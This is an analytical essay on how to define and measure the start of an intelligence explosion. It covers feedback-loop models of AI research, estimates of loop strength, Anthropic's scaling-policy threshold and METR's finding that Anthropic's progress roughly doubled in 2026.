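The table contains two thresholds that are easy to confuse. From r = 0 upward, the yearly gains don't shrink even if nobody adds researchers or chips, so one could fairly call progress self-sustaining. Progress is faster than exponential only above r = 1. A system with r = 0.5 would keep improving by more points every year without extra help, but few people would call that an explosion, because each doubling would take about 1.4 times as long as the last.

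Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the higher threshold, which requires the percentage growth rate to rise with the level of technology while all outside inputs, such as human labour, stay fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for an even stricter condition, in which ability reaches infinity at a finite date.

They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, write in a research note for METR (2026) that its competing definitions, one of which requires faster-than-exponential growth, have caused a lot of confusion. Someone who says recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore mean any of the marks above or something else.

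The higher mark is the better starting point for an intelligence explosion. AI has long improved roughly exponentially because companies keep adding researchers and computing power. A loop that could produce only steady yearly gains on its own would improve AI more slowly than people are used to.

### What happens when AI does the research

A standard model of research shows how automation could raise r above 1. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain why progress doesn't explode as knowledge accumulates. In Ord's notation, the model is

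dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is now the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β is above 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time efficiency doubles, the percentage gains made by the same researchers shrink to 71% of what they were.

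With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so percentage growth slows unless companies keep hiring more researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this fits the history of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research effort.

Once AI does the research, the number of researchers is no longer fixed. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. In the equation, L becomes the amount of computing power multiplied by A. Putting this into the model and holding computing power constant gives

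r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is therefore faster than exponential if λ is larger than β. With the numbers above, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which makes progress 1.6 times as fast, but ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the percentage gains to 71% of what they would otherwise be. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 15%, so each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. If the values of λ and β were swapped, r would be 0.8 and each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, even though AI was doing all the research.

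Handing the research to AI strengthens the loop, but whether the loop can then sustain itself depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Smith frames the whole debate similarly, as a question of whether ideas get harder to find faster or more slowly than AI gets better at finding them. The model includes only researchers and ideas. If researchers also need more computing power for experiments, doubling their number will produce less progress than in the model.

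### Very fast growth without an infinite end

When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and the curve reaches a vertical asymptote, a date at which ability would become infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Researchers who use such equations usually think that something will interrupt the process first, but that the curve may still describe a large part of the rise.

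In August 2026, Ord showed that growth can be faster than any exponential without having an asymptote. His first example replaces the power of A with A multiplied by its logarithm. This could happen if the number of artificial researchers is proportional to A, and each becomes a little more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another. The growth rate then keeps rising, but ability stays finite at every date.

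That equation covers a narrow set of cases. Ord's more important point is that, in practice, improvement comes in rounds. The howl from a microphone held near a loudspeaker seems continuous, but the sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before it can get louder. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. In AI development, each step may last months, and a smooth curve can hide this delay.

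If every round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability can't become infinite by that date. It can still grow very fast. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 2 and squares it every three months. A year later its ability is 65,536, more than 32,000 times what it was.

An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the rounds take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, halving each time, infinitely many of them fit into one year. Ability would then pass any level within that year, even if each round added only a single point. If the rounds instead take twelve months, six months, four months, three months and so on, the total time grows without limit, and no gain per round, however large, could produce an asymptote.

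Ord illustrates the first kind with a case that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If artificial researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they will then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year for the one after. At that rate, speed would become infinite after four years. In practice, new chips need factories, and each doubling has required more research than the last. Even for software, training a model must take some time. Ord concludes that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten each round of improvement.

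Infinite ability is therefore a poor test of when an intelligence explosion starts, or even of whether one occurs. Under Cunningham and colleagues' strict definition, the system's improvement of more than 32,000-fold in a year would not count as an intelligence explosion.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI has crossed the higher threshold. They multiply three factors, and if the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without more outside help.

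The first part is the return to research, which is how much algorithmic efficiency rises for each 1% increase in research effort. They use estimates that efficiency triples each year, so that reaching a given ability takes a third as much computing power as it did the year before. They assume that research effort, including staff and computing power for experiments, has also tripled each year, which makes the return 1. In Ord's notation, this return is λ divided by β, so a value of 1 would put even fully automated research exactly on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

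Another part is how much more capable a model becomes when algorithms improve. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Going by how scores have risen with computing power, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

There is almost no direct evidence about the remaining number, how much each extra point increases research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for progress to become self-accelerating. With the other two numbers fixed, each point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. At that rate, the 4.5 points from doubling efficiency would double research effort, which would be enough to double efficiency again.

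Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. This is a gain of about 9% per point, whereas meeting the 15% threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain overall. They conclude that the feedback loops are not currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

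Multiplying the three parts gives a loop strength of about 0.56. In the model, if outside inputs keep growing at the same rate, progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times, the pace it would have without the loop. AI could thus more than double the speed of AI development without coming close to self-sustaining acceleration.

But the estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it comes from people using a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. In the other direction, they list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when one counts every stage of building a model. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the result.

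| AI's effect on productivity | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Loop strength | Increase needed to reach 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 3 times | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 3 times | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 0.47 | 2.1 times |
| 4 times | 10 times | 1.18 | None |

The last row reverses the paper's conclusion using a figure from the paper's own list. This makes the finding much less secure than the comparison between 9% and 15% makes it look. The row doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold, though, because it combines a probable overestimate with the highest estimate of algorithmic progress. In their METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

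#### Naam's lower estimate

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more sceptical. He thinks the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, "let alone run away". His chart of the loop's strength draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model. If he also puts the threshold at 1, his range implies a current strength between 0.1 and 0.2.

With the paper's other numbers unchanged, a strength in that range would mean AI had made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025. Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's data about real research work, and his main assumption is that such data are a good guide to how much AI contributes. If OpenAI is not typical, or if many short tasks add up to more than they seem to, the loop is stronger than he thinks. He also argues that AI research has diminishing returns, so keeping up the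 pace takes exponentially more resources. He admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Naam and Cunningham's group therefore agree that the loop was below the threshold in September 2026, but they disagree about how far below. In Naam's account it still has most of the way to go, whereas a loop at 0.56 could cross the threshold after one or two more improvements in how useful AI is to researchers.

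#### After METR's November report

Both estimates came before METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In the model, a constant loop strength of 0.5 would double the long-run pace, so this finding doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. The finding is harder to reconcile with Naam's range, which would speed up progress by only 11% to 25% in the long run. But the speedup could be temporary. If AI suddenly makes researchers more productive, progress speeds up at once, then slows again as they use up the easier ideas.

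The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic staff reported about twice the productivity gain with the company's most capable internal model as they had with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% per point, productivity doubles in about five points. If the internal model is fewer than five points ahead of Mythos 5, these reports would put the loop above the threshold. But people tend to overestimate such gains, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that research as a whole speeds up less than the tasks AI helps with, because labour is only one input to research.

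METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express. This counts somewhat against Naam, who expects strong diminishing returns. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as a small reason to expect fewer bottlenecks, but notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. Because of this and other redactions, outsiders can't use the report to calculate a new loop strength.

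Smith describes an unresolved debate. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel expects algorithmic progress to become radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers, because it can practise on AI research problems whose answers a computer can check. He estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. Automated researchers would therefore greatly increase the supply of labour, but they would still need computing power for their experiments. Neither side has updated the September calculation with Anthropic's new results, and as of late November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no newer calibration of the loop.

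### Finding out whether the loop has crossed the line

A graph of progress can't show how strong a loop is, because that depends on how much slower research would have gone with a worse model, and companies don't normally run the same research programme twice. They could estimate this better by randomly assigning some teams the latest model and others the previous one. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would require teams using the newer model to do 15% more research. An effect that small would be hard to detect, because projects take months and a single good idea can be worth more than a hundred ordinary ones.

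Most of the useful data are private. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI has said the share of its research computing power devoted to coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests any estimate using older shares will soon be out of date.

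The role of computing power is particularly uncertain. If researchers can largely replace experiments with careful thought, adding many artificial researchers will speed up progress even with a fixed number of chips, but most ideas will have to wait for computing power if each needs its own compute-heavy experiment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labor can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings from the two versions of the model inconclusive.

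#### A loop that strengthens and then weakens

The loop's strength can also change while people try to measure it. It has probably risen, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. As AI takes over more kinds of research, each improvement in AI should affect more of the work. But the easiest improvements may run out, and in Burtsev's model, growing difficulty can end a period of self-amplification.

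Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, producing what they call growth spurts. These stall once the parts that AI can't speed up take most of the time, the same limit that AlphaEvolve's kernel faced. Other improvements have a ceiling. For example, a kernel that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

*Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will weaken the loop even as AI models become central to building their successors. As companies add agents and computing power, more of the work is wasted or repeated. In Jones's model, this would mean a low λ. The essay also cites Paul Allen's "complexity brake". Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that further progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence. This would mean a high β.

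This makes it hard to choose a single starting date. If the loop rises above 1 for six months, falls below it, and rises above it again two years later, one could date the explosion from either crossing, though the first might turn out to be a spurt. A sensible rule would count a crossing only if the loop then stays above 1 for several rounds, but nobody could confirm the start until those rounds were over.

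#### What belongs inside the loop

The strength of the loop also depends on which inputs count as outside help. The estimate of 0.56 leaves out the revenue that AI earns. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help to produce better models. Counting those chips as part of the loop makes it stronger. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops could produce an acceleration even if AI did not improve its own algorithms. These loops should be slower, because companies have to build data centres, and investors currently provide much of the money before AI has earned it.

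A loop might also accelerate only a narrow set of abilities. It is often easy to check whether a new algorithm is better, so AI may become extremely good at improving algorithms while remaining much worse at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic efficiency could pass the threshold without a similar acceleration in the abilities that matter to the wider economy. An employer waiting for a system that could run an office might therefore see nothing unusual during an explosion that AI companies would notice.

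Smith doubts that the distinction between explosive and ordinary progress matters much. He notes that in about three years AI went from struggling with simple addition to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and people don't call that an intelligence explosion. He has a point about the effects of AI, since a loop with a strength of 0.9 could change the world a great deal. But the distinction matters to a company that wants to slow down. Freezing budgets and staff would gradually slow progress below the threshold, whereas above it progress would keep accelerating with the people and chips the company already had. The company would then also have to limit how its researchers use AI.

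An estimate can serve that purpose without identifying the exact date of the crossing. If companies published the same calculation for every new model, a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 0.7 would be a warning, even if all three figures were too low.

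## The view that it starts when progress measurably speeds up

A company can notice that its models are improving faster than before without knowing how strong its feedback loop is. This suggests a simpler definition, in which an intelligence explosion starts when the pace of progress rises well above its baseline, mainly because of AI's own help.

This definition stays close to what people usually mean by the term, since the acceleration is what would leave officials and safety researchers too little time to react. Forecasters who use it don't have to decide which research skills matter most, because progress won't speed up if AI has mastered only the less important ones. They also don't have to predict how much a shortage of chips will slow research, because the measured pace already reflects it.

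This approach also answers Tyler's view that a compiler and a language model that writes code do not differ in kind. Compilers and chip-design software helped engineers throughout the baseline years, so the baseline already includes their help. A search engine that has learned from clicks at much the same pace for twenty years shows no speedup. By this standard, a language model that helps with AI research starts to matter when it speeds up progress beyond the baseline rate.

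The drawback is that people will recognise the start late, because it takes several models, finished over many months, to tell a steeper line from one unusually good model. A graph also can't show why progress has sped up, so someone has to investigate the cause separately.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable, includes a rule of this kind. Anthropic uses the rule to decide when it needs stronger precautions, not to date the start of an intelligence explosion, but the rule is the most precise version of this view that anyone has put into practice.

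The version that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to AI research and development.
2. The cause is plausibly that AI is automating this research, and not that computing power or other inputs are growing faster.

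In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the threshold as making two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Declaring the threshold crossed therefore has practical consequences for the company.

The baseline has to be the "fastest" earlier rate because otherwise a company could compare this year with a year in which it released almost nothing, making ordinary progress look dramatic. The rate also has to be "sustained" because otherwise one lucky month could set a baseline that nobody would ever double.

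But applying the first condition requires deciding when AI began to contribute much, because the baseline ends then. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points on some index in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. If AI began to contribute much at the end of 2024, the fastest earlier rate is 10 points a year, and the gain in 2026 is exactly double that, which meets the condition. If AI began to contribute much a year later, the fastest earlier rate is 12, and the gain in 2026 falls short of the 24 points required. And if the company decides that AI's contribution was still modest throughout 2026, the baseline rises to 20, and the company must gain 40 points in a year to meet the condition.

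Anthropic's records don't contain an obvious starting date. AI took over most of the company's coding between January 2025 and May 2026, and the point at which it was doing "much" of the work could fall almost anywhere in between. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, which puts all of 2025 in the earlier period. That is reasonable for comparing code output, but it doesn't show when AI started to matter for research.

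The exact date when AI began to contribute much matters less if progress was steady around that time. If Anthropic improved at the same rate from spring 2024 to autumn 2025, the baseline is the same whether that date was in January or September 2025. METR measured the company's progress roughly this way, with one rate before October 2025 and another after.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any change came from AI, and whether something was about to slow it down.

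Few outsiders have seen so much of an AI company's research. Passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the assessment list the main kinds of data:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency and of its models' strength at each stage of training
- training compute, staff numbers, and which employees were behind which advances
- code output, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done by itself
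- staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key people

Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and some topics were avoided in the interviews. METR also met often with the two employees it believes know the most about measuring the acceleration.

The public can see much less. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. If Anthropic did so, METR could disclose only that it had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check but thinks it was the right decision. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than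 would be ideal. Even the full evidence would have left some doubt, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to fit it together.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

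Most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because the interval accounts only for noise in the scores and not for the possibility that the scores may not measure progress well.

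METR had not expected a large acceleration. Because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, its staff thought a marked speedup would require a remarkable increase in something else. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. The result is somewhat more believable because it comes from people who expected a smaller one.

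#### One jump or a steeper line

The estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express reports that METR knew three of them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. In its technical document for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, before METR included the newest internal models.

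Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at the released models could argue that Claude Mythos was one large jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Suppose that models normally gain 10 points a year and that a single discovery adds another 9. They will gain 19 points that year, 1.9 times the usual number, and 10 points the year after. If a loop had permanently sped up research, models could also gain 19 points in the first year, but their gain in the second year would stay well above 10.

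The internal models make the one-jump explanation less likely, because scores continued to rise quickly after Mythos. But Anthropic finished all three within about four months, so they are weak evidence of whether the faster pace will last. Another year of models would be much better evidence than a more precise analysis of these three.

#### What the index could get wrong

Anthropic's index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and scores on these may rise faster than the ability to do work that is harder to judge. METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to less clearly defined tasks, and the rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment are a reason not to assume that it extends to them.

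METR also mentions that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the company gained 10 points a year in that period but would normally have gained 12, a gain of 19 points is 1.9 times its pace in those years but only about 1.6 times its normal pace, so part of the apparent acceleration would be a return to normal.

The measured pace could also be too low. Some of the growth rates METR examined seem to have risen further in recent months, so an average for the whole year may understate the pace in October. METR also saw signs that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

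Very capable models are also difficult to measure because tests run out of problems that are hard enough for them. Understanding AI made this point earlier in 2026 about METR's measurements of task length. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so it was hard to tell how much better it was than earlier models, or whether the apparent acceleration was real. An index that combines many benchmarks can add harder ones as models master the old ones, but its slope then depends on how well its maintainers judge the difficulty of the new tests relative to the old ones.

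### How much of the rise came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic is using more computing power than before, but it was also adding computing power during the baseline years. If a company triples its training compute every year, the added compute helps equally each year, so it can't explain a sudden acceleration. It could explain one only if the company had gone from tripling its compute each year to, say, multiplying it by ten.

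Other causes are harder to exclude. Rodriguez says a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks such causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's role grew over the following year. Its best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this number, so nobody else can check whether 80% is better supported than, say, 50%.

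Anthropic uses AI heavily. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, when Claude led 26% of the research. But staff told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions are still rare and mostly a near-future prospect. It is hard to estimate how much slower those people would have worked without AI.

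The 80% figure is also easy to misread. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI adds 0.72 and the pace without it would be 1.18. Progress is then 1.9 times as fast as it used to be but only about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and people can easily confuse the two comparisons.

Anthropic also might not have kept up its old pace without AI. If finding new ideas was getting harder fast enough, the pace without AI might have fallen to 0.8. AI would then account for more than the whole speedup, and progress would be about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI.

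#### What the researchers say about themselves

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered without much effort, and because a speedup for each person doesn't produce the same speedup for the company.

Cotra thinks 12 may nevertheless be about right. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment, has not seen the redacted material and gives only her own views. She argues that a model's ability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If the two contribute equally to growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth. Under other reasonable assumptions, algorithms matter somewhat more, which would lower the figure to about 2.5. She uses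 a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, as if each of them had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

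The agreement between her figure and the staff's is less impressive than it looks, because it depends heavily on the assumption that work and experiments matter equally. If they do, researchers would need to work about six times as fast to make discoveries 2.5 times as fast. If work had a weight of 70% and experiments 30%, they would need a speedup of only 3.7 times. With the weights reversed, they would need about 21 times, so the range is wide enough to fit almost any figure the staff could have given.

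METR has good reasons to distrust such reports. In May, it criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In February, METR (2026) had described an attempt to measure directly how AI affects the speed of open-source programmers. For the 47 new recruits, the confidence interval ran from −15% to +9%, so METR could not show that AI had any effect. Some developers nonetheless reported very large speedups. METR thinks the true effect may have been much larger than it measured, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

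Asking people how much faster AI makes them can mislead even when they answer accurately. A researcher might use AI to spend half an hour on an interactive chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. She is twenty times as fast at that task, but she would never have built the chart without AI, and it may improve her research only slightly. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers mainly about how much more value they created with AI.

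Measuring code output avoids the problem of self-reports, but code output can grow faster than research progress. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed amounts. Even if coding became instant, they could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code must mean that the other work sped up too, or that people now write more code for each project. METR's Thomas Kwa built a model of this trade-off and concluded that AI has plausibly more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, though he says others at METR disagree.

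### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe that AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the company was less sure of this than before, partly because its models had mastered its best task-based tests.

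METR reviewed the public report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic's own estimates then rose. According to Mowshowitz, the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The Haiku document's figure was 1.7, and METR's was 1.9.

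In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Companies have legal reasons to mention every serious risk there, so the wording may be more cautious than Anthropic's real view. Still, a company that thought the threshold was years away would have no reason to write "imminently".

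Cotra went further the same week, saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of METR's assessment and the policy.

She has a strong case on the second condition. The policy only requires it to be plausible that AI is the cause, and METR thinks that AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Her case on the first condition is weaker. The best estimate is 1.9, just under 2, and the confidence interval extends well below that. METR compared the past year with Anthropic's typical pace before October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic progressed unusually fast for, say, nine months of that earlier period, the ratio to that faster pace would be lower than 1.9. The policy also concerns overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks.

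On the other hand, Anthropic would meet the condition if it merely expected progress to be twice as fast. That would be a reasonable expectation, since growth seems to have picked up further in recent months and METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year. However, METR has little confidence in its view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as it received more information. Cotra is probably right in substance, but a company that wanted to read its policy strictly could still disagree.

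McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that the effect was difficult to quantify exactly. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy. By 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) was referring readers to a TechCrunch article headlined with the claim that Anthropic "warns that it's very close to RSI capability", which the headline explains as self-building AI. Being close to that capability is different from having doubled the pace of progress, because people could still be doing much of the research when the pace doubles.

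If Anthropic has crossed its line, it is hard to say when. Progress sped up around October 2025, but METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part at the time. By October 2026, AI was probably the main cause. The first condition may therefore have been met months before the second, and the public evidence only narrows the start to somewhere between those two dates.

### The earlier rise in 2024

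Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Hardly anyone thinks that AI caused this 2024 speedup by helping researchers, though it was proportionally as large as the one METR found at Anthropic a year and a half later.

Epoch AI has also looked for acceleration in four other measures. It fitted several kinds of curve, including straight lines and curves that bend upward, to part of the past data and checked how well each predicted the rest. It reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four: its capabilities index, the length of tasks that models can complete (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematical ability. The acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

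Developers train reasoning models partly on the models' own attempts at problems, which creates a kind of feedback loop, as when a search engine learns from clicks on its own rankings. But this loop made the models better at mathematics without making researchers much faster. In early 2025, AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code.

The 2024 rise shows why the second condition in Anthropic's policy is necessary. A new training method nearly doubled the pace of progress, which would have come close to counting as an intelligence explosion under a rule based only on the graph. The 2024 rise also raises some doubt about 2026, since another new method could have the same effect and Anthropic would want to keep it secret. The best available reply is that METR's staff saw much of the confidential evidence and still thought that AI was the main cause.

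#### Why the two rises can't simply be multiplied

If progress became 1.9 times as fast in 2024 and 1.9 times as fast again in late 2025, it would now be about 3.6 times (1.9 × 1.9) as fast as it was before April 2024. The table shows the pace in each period, with the pace before April 2024 set to 1, assuming both rises applied to the same models and the same index.

| Baseline period | Average pace in that period | Pace since October 2025, compared with the baseline |
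| --- | --- | --- |
| Before April 2024 | 1 | 3.6 times |
| October 2023 to October 2025 | 1.7 | 2.2 times |
| April 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.9 times |
| October 2025 to October 2026 | 3.6 | The same |

Depending on the baseline, Anthropic would be far past a threshold of 2, just past it, just short of it or far short of it. Under the company's policy, the right row depends on when AI began to contribute substantially. If AI was already doing so in spring 2024, the first row applies. If it started around October 2025, the third row applies, because the policy requires the fastest earlier rate as the baseline.

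The real figures are harder to combine than this, because Epoch tracks the best model from any company, while METR measured only Anthropic's models. When a company is catching up with its rivals, its scores rise faster than the industry's best score, even if the rivals keep improving at their old pace. Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low, so its scores may not show the 2024 rise at the same size or time.

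The periods also overlap. If METR's "before" includes the months from October 2023 to April 2024, it mixes the slower pace with the faster one. In that case, even if Anthropic's models had followed Epoch's trend exactly, the baseline for METR's 1.9 would be 1.7 times the oldest pace, not 1.9 times, and today's pace would be about 3.2 times the oldest. METR's broader conclusion uses a baseline that starts in March 2024, which would avoid nearly all of this mixing. Cotra says the comparison is with the twelve months before October 2025, which would avoid it completely. All three descriptions refer to the same assessment, so careful readers can come away with different baselines.

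Points on the two indexes may not mean the same thing either. An index with more difficult benchmarks could show a large gain between two strong models where another index shows a small one, just as an exam with many very hard questions spreads out the best students more than an easier exam does. Anthropic's index also includes models that Epoch has not been able to test.

Finally, multiplying the estimates compounds their uncertainty. Even if Epoch's 1.9 is exact, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 means the combined figure could be anywhere from 2.9 to 5.3. Scoring all of Anthropic's models on one index and fitting the whole series at once would be a better way to compare today's pace with that of 2023.

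### One company and the rest of the industry

Even a well-measured acceleration at Anthropic would not establish that AI as a whole has sped up. Naam's data from OpenAI, for example, show much slower progress on real research tasks than Anthropic's figures suggest. Anthropic could also be improving quickly by adopting methods that rivals discovered earlier, which would not advance the industry's best models.

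Combining companies' figures can show an acceleration that none of them has experienced. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic came to make up more of the total.

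For example, if one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. An index that follows the industry's best model has a similar weakness. If a faster-improving company takes the lead, the index starts rising faster even though no company has sped up.

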